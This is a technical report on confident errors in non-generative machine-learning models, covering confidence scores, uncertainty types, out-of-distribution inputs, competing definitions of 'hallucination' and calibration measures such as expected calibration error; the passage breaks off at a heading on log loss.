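# Confident Error in Non-Generative Machine Learning Models

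## What these models output and how they express confidence

Non-generative machine-learning models return a label, a number or a choice among given options, rather than composing text, images or sound. They are used to filter spam, estimate prices and score credit. Some of their outputs are false but have a high stated probability, such as 99%. Some researchers call these errors hallucinations, while others object to the word. The errors cause trouble in practice because people use the stated probability to decide which outputs to check and which to act on.

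*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two errors by EfficientNet, an image classifier from the same year. It labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and another "stone wall" with 87.63%. Image classifiers have since become more accurate, but accuracy on familiar classes does not rule out confident errors on other inputs. A 2025 position paper, *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, argues that a classifier trained only on its own classes cannot be expected to recognise an input that belongs to none of them. For example, a model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane.

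### Five kinds of model

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training a spam filter, for example, means adjusting its weights until its scores separate messages that people have marked as spam from those they have marked as ordinary mail. A regressor predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and training it means choosing weights that keep the squared differences between its predictions and the recorded values small.

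Nearest-neighbour models do little learning beyond storing the training examples. For a new input, they find the *k* most similar examples and return the majority class or the average of their values. A film service can recommend titles this way, using the ratings of viewers whose past choices are most similar to the user's.

Recursive least squares (RLS) updates a linear regression with each new observation instead of refitting it from scratch. It shifts the coefficients in proportion to the latest prediction error. A speakerphone can use RLS to track how sound travels through a room from the loudspeaker to the microphone, and so subtract the echo.

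A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the reward for that action only. For example, a news site can use one to test several headlines for the same story. The bandit keeps an average click rate for each headline, but it gets no data on whether a reader would have clicked a headline that the site did not show.

Here, "non-generative" refers to what a model outputs. Statisticians use "generative" in a different sense. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gives the usual statistical distinction. A generative classifier models the joint probability p(x, y) of inputs and labels, applies Bayes' rule to get p(y|x), and picks the most likely label. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, or learns a direct map from inputs to labels. The paper's standard examples are naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression,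 which is discriminative. A naive Bayes spam filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then multiplies those frequencies together as if the words were independent. It is generative in the statistical sense, but this report counts it as non-generative because it gives the user only a label.

The statistical line between generative and discriminative models isn't very sharp either. Azeraf (2020) shows in *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* that one can also compute naive Bayes discriminatively, and that logistic regression is then a special case of it. The division still affects how much data a model needs. In Ng and Jordan's analysis, logistic regression reaches an error as low as or lower than that of naive Bayes once data are plentiful, but naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with far fewer examples. The division can also affect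 confidence. Suppose that two words always occur together and that each is ten times as frequent in spam as in ordinary mail. The second word adds no information, so with even prior odds the correct probability of spam is 10/11, or 91%. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gives 100/101, or 99%.

### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence means the certainty a model assigns to its output. Each kind of model computes it differently, and the resulting numbers do not all measure the same thing.

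Most neural-network classifiers use softmax, a function that turns the scores z₁, z₂, … of the classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

Softmax converts scores of 2 and 0 into 88% and 12%, and scores of 5 and 0 into 99.3% and 0.7%. Only the differences between scores matter, so 102 and 100 also give 88% and 12%. The percentages must sum to 100% over the listed classes, so nothing is left for "none of these" unless someone has added it as a class.

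A regressor can state its confidence as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. For a straight line fitted to n points with normally distributed noise, the textbook interval at input x is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted value, s is the typical size of the errors on the training data, x̄ is the mean of the training inputs, and t is a constant slightly above 2 for a 95% interval and a moderate sample size n. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new outcome around the line, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about where the line is.

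For 95% intervals, Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, where the interval contains the truth in 95% of cases averaged over all inputs, from conditional coverage, where it does so for (almost) every single input. Marginal coverage is a much weaker guarantee. If one patient in fifty has a rare condition, intervals that miss for every one of those patients can still reach 95% coverage overall. They remark that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case and has little use for the average.

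A nearest-neighbour classifier's confidence in a class is the share of the nearest training examples that belong to that class. If four of the five nearest examples belong to class A, the model outputs 80% for A. With five neighbours it can output only six values, and in the basic version of the method the distance to the neighbours does not affect the result.

RLS carries a covariance matrix P along with its coefficients, a table of how uncertain each coefficient is and how the uncertainties hang together. With a single coefficient P is just a number, and the update after an observation at input x is

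1/P_new = 1/P_old + x²

The user starts P at a large value, such as 100, to represent ignorance. Ten observations at x = 1 reduce it to about 0.1. P times the noise variance gives the variance of the coefficient, which is used to calculate the variance of any prediction. The formula for P does not include the observed outcomes, so P shrinks at the same rate whether the predictions have been good or bad.

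Many bandit algorithms use a bound on each action's average reward. A common rule for rewards between 0 and 1 adds a margin of √(2 ln t / n) to the observed average, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of rounds in which the algorithm chose that action. It then picks the action with the highest total. After 1,000 rounds, the margin is 0.17 for an action with 500 trials and 1.18 for one with only 10. The second margin is wider than the whole range of possible rewards, so the bound excludes nothing. A small margin means that the long-run average is well known, but it doesn't make a single outcome, such as whether the next reader clicks, any easier to predict.

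Many systems don't show users any measure of confidence. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) contrasts standard learning algorithms, which return a single point prediction, with uncertainty-equipped ones, which return a set of possible outputs. Sometimes the model computes a confidence score but the software around it discards the score, as when a spam filter puts a message with a 51% spam probability in the same folder as one with 99.9%. Other models never compute a score. A regressor trained only to keep squared errors small, for example, outputs only a best guess. In both cases, the user sees only the prediction and has little choice but to treat it as certain.

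### Noise and ignorance

A probability of 50% can reflect randomness in the outcome or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. The result of a fair coin toss is uncertain because the process is random, and more information doesn't help. Someone who speaks no Swahili is also uncertain whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, which in machine learning comes mostly from a lack of data.

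A single probability cannot convey both how likely an outcome is and how much evidence supports that estimate. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the chance of heads, averaged over all the biases, is 1/2. It is also 1/2 for a coin known to be fair. Someone who sees only the output therefore cannot tell whether a 50% reflects knowledge or ignorance, or whether a 99% is based on ten thousand similar cases or none.

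The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when the model gets a second, in which case the apparent noise was missing information. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call the discussion of the two kinds incoherent because researchers use "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. They also stress that a model's uncertainty follows from its own assumptions, which may not match reality. This matters most under misspecification, when the model cannot represent the true relation. In a position paper, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show that the resulting bias leads methods that separate the two kinds to overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. For example,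 when a model fits a straight line to a curve, the misfit looks like noise, and more data make the line's position seem more certain.

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample in which inputs can be 0 or 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are coin flips. The learner must predict the label at 1, which is fixed by a hidden bit. Observations at 0 carry no information about that bit, so no number of them reduces the uncertainty at 1, although a single observation at 1 would remove it.

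Young also treats a noisy version, in which the label at 1 differs from the hidden bit with probability ε. For ε = 0.1, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.37 (in natural-log units) and stays there however many observations are made at 0, while ten observations at 1 reduce it to below 0.01. The example is artificial. If even a small share of the training inputs falls at 1, the uncertainty does shrink with more data, though n observations barely reduce it unless that share is at least of the order of 1/n. So when an output is doubtful, it is often more useful to ask where the data came from before asking how many observations there were.

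### Inputs unlike the training data

Most models rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, which is that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different distribution, such as a selfie uploaded to a food classifier, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

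Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two ways in which the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. In their example, a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass is given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog". Under semantic shift, the relation itself changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is given an image of a fox.

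Electricity demand can undergo both kinds of shift at once. An unusually hot summer brings temperatures that are missing from the training data, and if people respond to heat as they always have, that is covariate shift. Rooftop solar panels cause the other kind, because they change how much power a town draws from the grid at a given temperature. Covariate shift need not do harm by itself. If the true relation is a straight line and the model has found that line, its predictions hold at any temperature. Covariate shift does harm when the model is misspecified, or when the training data were not enough to determine which of several relations is true.

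Papers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, counts only semantic shift and treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that the term is ambiguous enough to create risk, and they sort OOD data into four types. They worry that progress on one type can be mistaken for progress on all of them. For example, a detector with an excellent published score on semantic shift, such as images of foxes given to a classifier that was trained only on other animals, may never have been tested on covariate shift, such as images of dogs in raincoats.

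### Six points and a query

A very small data set is enough to put these ideas to work. There is one input, x, and there are two classes.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | A | A | B | B | B | ? |

The query at x = 100 lies 91 units from the nearest training point, while the training points span only 8 units. Any prediction there is extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the region the training inputs cover.

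Whether B is the right answer at x = 100 depends on what x and the classes represent, but the model receives only the numbers. If x is the rise of a river in metres, and A and B mean a dry street and a flooded one, B is obviously right. If x is the diameter of a fruit in centimetres, and A and B mean cherries and oranges, an object a metre across is almost certainly neither.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, which shows what the data leave undetermined. It keeps every rule from a chosen family that fits all the training examples and checks whether these rules give the same label for the query. If the rules have the form "A below some threshold, B above it", the threshold can lie anywhere between 3 and 7, and every such rule gives B at x = 100. If rules of the form "B between two limits, A elsewhere" are allowed, the upper limit can lie anywhere above 9, so some rules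 give B at x = 100 and others give A. The six points were the same in both cases, so the agreement in the first came from the choice of family. A thousand more observations between 1 and 9 would locate the lower limit precisely but leave the upper one as uncertain as before, much as in Young's construction. One labelled example at 100 would settle the query.

At x = 100, a model could return B with a high probability, return B with a low one, divide the probability evenly between A and B, or withhold an answer, which researchers call abstention. The six points do not determine which of these outputs is honest, in the sense that the model's stated confidence goes no further than its evidence.

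## Deciding which errors count as hallucination

Suppose the model in the six-point example classifies an object a metre across as B, an orange, with 99% probability. Researchers disagree on whether to call this confident error a hallucination. Some definitions require only a false output. Others also require that the model be confident, that the input be unlike the training data, or that the model generate text or images. The choice of definition affects published results, because the same errors can include many hallucinations under one definition and none under another.

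### How the word changed its meaning

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to useful detail added to an image. *Just noise in the neurons* (von Csefalvay, 2025), an essay against the term, traces this use to a 2000 paper in which Baker and Kanade enlarged low-resolution pictures of faces. Their method filled in the extra pixels with plausible detail. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) reports that researchers at the time regarded such detail as an asset.

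The use of "hallucination" for errors came from machine translation. In 2017 researchers described translations that read fluently but had nothing to do with the source text, and others later called these hallucinations. Researchers working on automatic summaries then extended the term to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026). In computer vision, the term came to include detecting objects that are not in the picture. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it spread to medicine, law and other fields, mostly for false statements by chatbots. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before that date.

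In image enhancement, added detail can now count as a fault. A sharpened telescope image that shows a nonexistent galaxy is worse than a blurred one. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on such errors in astronomy and other imaging, notes that researchers have no agreed framework for detecting or measuring them. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) remarks that "hallucination" has no universal definition, and gives the example of medical imaging, where a model can invent a realistic-looking structure that misleads a diagnosis.

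Maleki and colleagues looked for a common meaning of "hallucination" by searching 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023. The searches returned 3,753 records, of which 333 defined the term, directly or through another paper. The definitions differed on basic features; for example, some described the output as inaccurate and others as nonsensical. The review covered only definitions for large language models and left out face hallucination, so this wide disagreement concerned a single kind of system and did not include uses of the word for spam filters or price models.

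### What the definitions require

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, apply the word "hallucination" to image classifiers and object detectors. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives the box a class and a score. It is non-generative because it creates no new images. The researchers define hallucination as a confident but nonsensical or irrelevant output on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which they take to be an input that belongs to none of the training classes. They mention that in-distribution inputs can also produce such outputs, but they study only the OOD case.

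Their method of counting hallucinations is looser than their definition. They take images that should contain no object of any known class, run the detector, apply a filter meant to catch OOD objects, and count every remaining box. The formula ignores the detector's confidence, so a box with a middling score counts as much as one with a score of 0.99. The count is also wrong if the images contain known objects, and the same paper reports that up to 13% of the objects in common OOD test sets belong to known classes. If a detector correctly found a car in such an image, and the filter kept the box, it would count as a hallucination.

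In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which must label a fox as one or the other. They describe such a label as effectively a "hallucination" of the classifier and set no minimum confidence. For language models, they count any incorrect response as a hallucination, whether or not the prompt resembles the training data, so they use the word more broadly for language models than for classifiers.

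The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term for systems that generate false content and present it confidently, and includes outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict something the system stated earlier. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also includes confidence in its definition, describing hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. But the NIST volume covers only systems that produce synthetic content such as text, images or video, so it excludes a credit-scoring model that gives a reliable borrower a 99% probability of default.

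Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the widest definition, which they designed to cover most of the others. They define truth relative to a reference world, which is whatever the evaluator decides to treat as true. This is the source document for a summary and the real world for a factual question. The evaluator must also state which part of that world the model can see and which source prevails when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if and only if it contains a claim, observable to the user, that is false in the reference world. Claims that nobody can check count as unknown and do not make an output a hallucination.

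The paper's opening example shows why the reference world matters. A language model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is false if the reference world is the passage, but true if it is the real world. The definition does not mention confidence, and it applies whether or not the input resembles the training data.

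### Objections to the word itself

Some critics want to drop the word "hallucination" rather than define it better. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in a psychiatry journal. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, whereas AI systems have no perceptions and their errors come from data and prompts. The second is that the metaphor links a software fault to an illness, especially schizophrenia, and so adds to the stigma patients face. NIST reports a related concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines.

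Von Csefalvay's criticism of the term "hallucination" is the most relevant to non-generative models. He argues that a chatbot's falsehoods are no more mysterious than a regression model missing the correct value or a classifier returning the wrong class, which people already call "being wrong". He rejects "confabulation" for the same reasons. His comparison relies on errors by classifiers and regressors being ordinary, so anyone who also calls those errors hallucinations can no longer use it to explain a chatbot's falsehoods.

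The replacements that Maleki and colleagues collected include "hasty generalisation", for claims that are too strong for the limited data behind them. It suits a classifier better than most of the alternatives, which refer to invented text. A model that extends the six-point pattern to x = 100 is generalising hastily whether or not its answer is right. "Being wrong" and the definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues both depend on whether the answer is right, and the same answer, B, is right for the river but wrong for the fruit.

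### Applying the widest definition to a classifier

Take a classifier that was trained on cats and dogs and returns "dog" for a photograph of a cat. Under the definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the reference world. Here it consists of the animals that were in front of the camera, with the rule that each photograph shows exactly one.
2. State what the model can see, which is the pixels.
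3. Decide which source prevails in a conflict. If the owner and a hired annotator disagree about the animal, the owner's word could prevail.
4. Extract the claims from the output. There is one, "this is a dog".
5. Check the claim against the reference world. The animal is a cat, so the claim is false and the output is a hallucination.

None of these steps depends on this particular photograph, so every misclassification would count as a hallucination. The definition refers to a language model's output, but its logic does not require a language model. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe comparison with a fixed correct label as a special case of their framework.

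They nevertheless deny that every wrong answer is a hallucination. They reserve the term for errors that come from a false picture of the world, and they list label noise, distribution shift, adversarial perturbations (input changes made to cause an error) and misaligned incentives as other sources of error. But these sources are causes, and the formal definition concerns only the output. If a classifier labels a fox "dog" because of distribution shift, "this is a dog" is still a false claim that the user can observe. Their worked examples also apply the term without examining causes. In one, a language model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won, and they call this a hallucination because the claim is false.

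An error that involves no false claim is not a hallucination. An AI agent that clicks a real button on a web page, but the wrong one for its task, has made what some researchers call a planning error. Classifiers seldom make errors of this kind because their whole output is usually a single claim. The exception is a label that works as a decision. A screening program might flag every scan with more than a 5% probability of a tumour, because missing a tumour does far more harm than taking a second look. Most of the flagged patients may be healthy, but if the flag means "a doctor should look at this scan", every flag can still be correct.

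One could still deny that the remaining errors are hallucinations by adding the cause to the definition, so that a false label counts only if it comes from a false internal picture of the world. An evaluator would then have to look inside the model. It isn't clear what to look for in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which consists of stored examples and a rule for comparing them. Under the current definition, a classifier's "hallucinations" are just its misclassifications, except where the labels are really decisions.

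All of this assumes that a label is a claim. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), a study of how to detect false objects in the output of vision-language models, separates mentions of an object that assert nothing from hallucinated ones, and measures how often detection methods flag the former by mistake. A classifier's label could similarly mean "this is a dog", or only "of the two classes available, dog has the higher score". The second reading is true even when the animal is a fox. Liu, Gangal and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the evaluation. For classifiers, the sensible guide is how people use the output. If a farm's camera opens a gate whenever the label is "dog", the farm is using the label to mean "this is a dog".

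For regressors, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a false prediction. If predictions had to be exact, a predicted price of $312,450 for a house that sells for $312,900 would be a hallucination, as would almost every other prediction of a continuous quantity. The evaluator has to set a tolerance, such as 5% of the sale price, or judge the prediction interval instead of the single number.

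### What "70% likely" claims

Many classifiers return a probability with the label, which changes the claim. Liu, Gangal and colleagues say that evaluators should distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Their definition covers hedged statements only if they are falsifiable, and they give "X is 70% likely to be true" as an example. They do not explain what would make such a statement false, and they concede that probabilistic claims may need separate rules.

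Suppose the classifier returns "dog, 70%". If the reference world contains only facts about individual animals, the probability that this animal is a dog is either 1 or 0. The 70% output is then false, as is any other probability between 0 and 1. This standard is unsuitable because it would penalise a model for expressing uncertainty.

The reference world could contain frequencies instead. Each output would then mean that about 70 in every 100 photographs with this score show dogs. If 70 of them do, all 100 outputs are true, including the 30 for photographs of cats. If only 50 do, all 100 are false, including the 50 correctly labeled "dog". The definition then becomes a test of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right, and no longer picks out individual errors.

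A third option is to compare the 70% with the true probability of "dog" given exactly these pixels. The designer of a simulation can know that probability, but nobody knows it for photographs. Even if it were known, one would still have to decide how far from it a stated probability may be before it counts as false.

Whether an error counts as hallucination depends partly on what the software shows the user, even when the model and its internal score are the same. If the software labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the label is false, but if it displays "dog, 70%", it is stating a probability, which may be correct even though the animal is a cat.

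### Bicycles with missing parts

The best-known experiment to apply the word "hallucination" to object detectors tested them on absent objects. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination in Object Detection*, collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles in a data set called DelftBikes. For each photograph, annotators marked the position of 22 parts, such as the saddle, bell and front wheel, and recorded whether each was intact, damaged, absent or occluded. When a part was absent, they marked where it would most likely have been. The intended application was inspection, where falsely reporting that a part is present can let an incomplete product reach a customer.

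Kayhan and colleagues trained three detectors, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv3, on 8,000 of the photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. The detectors' training examples were all intact or damaged parts. The team also trained an ordinary multi-label classifier, which gives a yes or no for each part without locating it. They then calculated recall, the share of a group of parts that a model reports as present. Recall should be high for parts that are present and low for missing ones.

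| Model | Present parts reported | Missing parts reported |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% |
| Multi-label classifier | 91% | 32% |

These figures ignore location, so a "saddle" box anywhere in the picture counts. When the box had to overlap substantially with the place where the part would have been, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 still reported about 20% of missing parts and Faster R-CNN 14%. Kayhan and colleagues admit that the marked positions of missing parts are partly guesswork. They suspect that the detectors rely on context, but left testing this to later work. The photographs show bicycles in similar poses, so the frame's position is a good guide to where the saddle should be.

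In these results, Kayhan and colleagues count both absent and occluded parts as "missing", and the occluded group includes parts that are only partly covered. A detector that reports a half-covered saddle has made no error. Across the whole data set, 19.5% of parts are absent and 14% are occluded, so occluded parts make up about 42% of the missing ones. If the test set has the same proportions, then even on the most favourable assumption, that each model reported every occluded part, RetinaNet would have reported about 64% of the absent parts and YOLOv3 about 60%. The 32% for Faster R-CNN and the classifier is smaller than the occluded share, so in principle it could consist of occluded parts alone. The paper shows an example of Faster R-CNN detecting an absent front wheel, but one cannot tell from the overall figure how common such errors were.

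The experiment shows that detectors report parts that are not there, but it does not measure how often they do so confidently. The recall formula counts a missing part as detected if the model returned a box with enough overlap, and the paper gives no minimum score for the box. Kayhan and colleagues remark that low-confidence false detections have little effect on the standard measure of detector quality, which they think is why researchers had largely ignored the problem. Some of RetinaNet's 79% may therefore be boxes that the model scored as doubtful. The models that reported more of the present parts also reported more of the missing ones, as they would if their cut-offs were more lenient.

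All four models are now old. Wu and colleagues also found false detections with RT-DETR, a newer detector, but they tested it on images containing no known objects rather than images of known objects with a part removed.

### What language-model errors have to do with classifiers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that connects hallucination with classification. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and ask how often a language model must produce them after pretraining, the stage in which it learns the distribution of a large body of text. They compare this with a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must decide whether a piece of text is valid or an error.

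Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The training data contain only valid texts. To test the classifier, one draws half the cases from the training distribution and half at random from E. The classifier is the language model itself. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem for a model without prompts is

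err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is the share of test cases the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Twice err_IIV is the share of valid cases that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid cases rejected differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates a rejected text. Each rejected valid text has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these texts add at most |V|/|E| to that probability, and the rest comes from rejected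 errors. Adding these bounds shows that twice err_IIV is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The theorem's version for questions uses the ratio of valid to wrong answers, here 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier gets 30% of cases wrong and δ is 0.02, the language model must answer at least 57% of such questions wrongly. The classifier does badly here because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should be wrong about birthdays at least 20% of the time, apart from small correction terms.

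The inequality implies that a calibrated language model will generate errors if telling valid texts from errors is hard. It does not imply that a model whose classifier does well will generate few errors, because a small err_IIV makes the right-hand side small or even negative. The theorem also depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of questions, but it will then be poorly calibrated.

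The theorem's classifier is a language model with a cut-off, and err_IIV is an ordinary error rate on an artificial half-and-half mixture. The theorem does not use the confidence of a classifier's individual answers, so we cannot use it to work out how many of the errors were confident. It therefore does not prove that classifiers hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute language-model errors to facts without a pattern, model families that cannot represent the true relation, inputs unlike the training data and errors in the training data. Each of these can also make a spam filter or a price model wrong.

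The two tasks are most alike in multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, where a language model picks one of C given options, as a classifier does. The bound becomes 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model in the family can reach. With two options the factor is 1, and with four it is 1.5. Even here, the bound limits how often the model is right and does not depend on the probability it assigns to a wrong choice.

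### Whether every false positive would count

A natural objection to the wide definition is that it counts every false positive as a hallucination. If a spam filter sends an invitation to the junk folder, the claim "this is spam" is false and visible to the user. False negatives would also count, since "this is ordinary mail" is false when applied to an advertisement for pills. The filter's hallucination rate would then equal its error rate, so the new term would add no information.

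For language models, Liu, Gangal and colleagues consider the word "hallucination" too well established to ban, and they think that an explicit reference world at least makes different results comparable. That is a reasonable defence for chatbots, where the word covers several incompatible measures. It is much weaker for classifiers, which already have clear terms: false positives, false negatives and error rates. Stating the reference world is still useful for classifiers, for example to establish whether a test measures agreement with the facts or with an annotator's labels, but it does not require calling the errors hallucinations.

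The objection has less force against definitions that require confidence. A user who sees a false positive at 55% can tell that the model could easily be wrong, whereas a user who sees one at 99% has reason to act without checking. The term "confident error" covers only the second kind. It means a false output for which the model's estimated probability of error was below a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 5%, a false "spam" label at 97% is a confident error because the estimated probability of error was 3%, but one at 55% is not. The term applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

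A model can make confident errors without being overconfident. If a filter labels 10,000 messages with 99% probability each and its probabilities are accurate, about 100 of those labels will still be wrong. To find out whether a model is overconfident, one has to compare the number of confident errors with the number its probabilities imply.

The table below applies the main definitions to six errors, with a threshold of 5% for confident errors. It has no column for NIST's "confabulation" because that term covers only generative systems and would exclude all six. In the stale estimate, someone has moved a speakerphone, and its RLS estimate of one echo coefficient has not yet adjusted to the new position. In the last row, a bandit algorithm shows the less popular of two headlines to learn more about it.

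| Case | Wu and colleagues: confident nonsense on an OOD input | Liu, Pourreza and colleagues: forced label for an unseen class | Liu, Gangal and colleagues: false observable claim | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise: many wolves in the training data carry the label "dog", and the model returns "dog, 97%" for a wolf | No, the input is familiar | No, wolves were in the training data | Yes if the reference is the animal, no if it is the faulty labels | Yes |
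| Near-boundary mistake: "cat, 52%" for a dog | No | No | Yes if the user sees only "cat"; with the 52% shown, it depends on how often such scores are right | No |
| OOD label: "dog, 98%" for a fox, from a model trained on cats and dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes if the user sees only "dog"; with the 98% shown, it depends on how often such scores are right | Yes |
| Absent object: "saddle, 97%" on a bicycle without one | No, bicycles and saddles are familiar | No | Yes if the user sees only "saddle"; with the 97% shown, it depends on how often such scores are right | Yes |
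| Stale estimate: a 99% interval of 0.77 to 0.83 when the true value is now 0.50 | No, the definition covers classifiers and detectors | No | Yes if the interval is read as a plain claim about the value | Yes |
| Bad bandit choice: the less popular headline | No | No | No, unless the software presents it as the best one | No, a choice made to gather data is not a false output |

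## Measuring confident error

A calibrated model that returns 1,000 labels with 99% confidence each should get about 10 of them wrong. If 30 are wrong, the model is almost certainly overconfident. When errors are independent, a calibrated model would make 15 or more in about 8% of such batches, but 30 or more in fewer than one in a million. Small batches provide much weaker evidence. Three errors in 100 labels is also triple the expected number, yet a calibrated model would make at least that many 8% of the time.

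Errors are often not independent. If a dirty lens spoils 20 photographs in a row, the 20 wrong labels are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. They still indicate a fault, but it may be in the camera rather than the model.

### Counting errors above a threshold

The most direct measure is the confident-error rate, the share of a model's confident outputs that are wrong. Suppose a spam filter's labels count as confident when it gives them more than 95% confidence. If it returns 2,000 such labels and 60 are wrong, the rate is 3%. If the average confidence of those labels is 98.5%, the filter's probabilities imply 30 errors, half the actual number.

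Dividing the 60 errors by all the filter's outputs, say 10,000, gives 0.6%. That figure helps estimate the total harm, but a model can lower it by being confident less often. Both rates count an error at 95.1% confidence the same as one at 99.99% and exclude an error at 94.9%. A strict threshold may also leave too few outputs for a reliable rate.

### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among all outputs with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p, for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite test set, because few outputs have exactly the same confidence. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the n test outputs into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence:

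ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of outputs in a bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. If one bin holds 600 outputs with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and another holds 400 with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.6, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

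ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and its value depends on how the outputs are binned. For example, a model might give 100 outputs a confidence of 0.92, all of them correct, and another 100 a confidence of 0.98, with 90 correct. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap disappears. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) consider ECE comparisons unreliable for this kind of reason. Their benchmark of calibration methods, *CalArena*, reports that two papers on the same method can reach contradictory conclusions.

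A low ECE does not make a model useful either. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that a model can be calibrated by predicting the base rate for every input. If 30% of all mail is spam, a filter that outputs "30% spam" for every message is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate spam from other mail.

### Log loss

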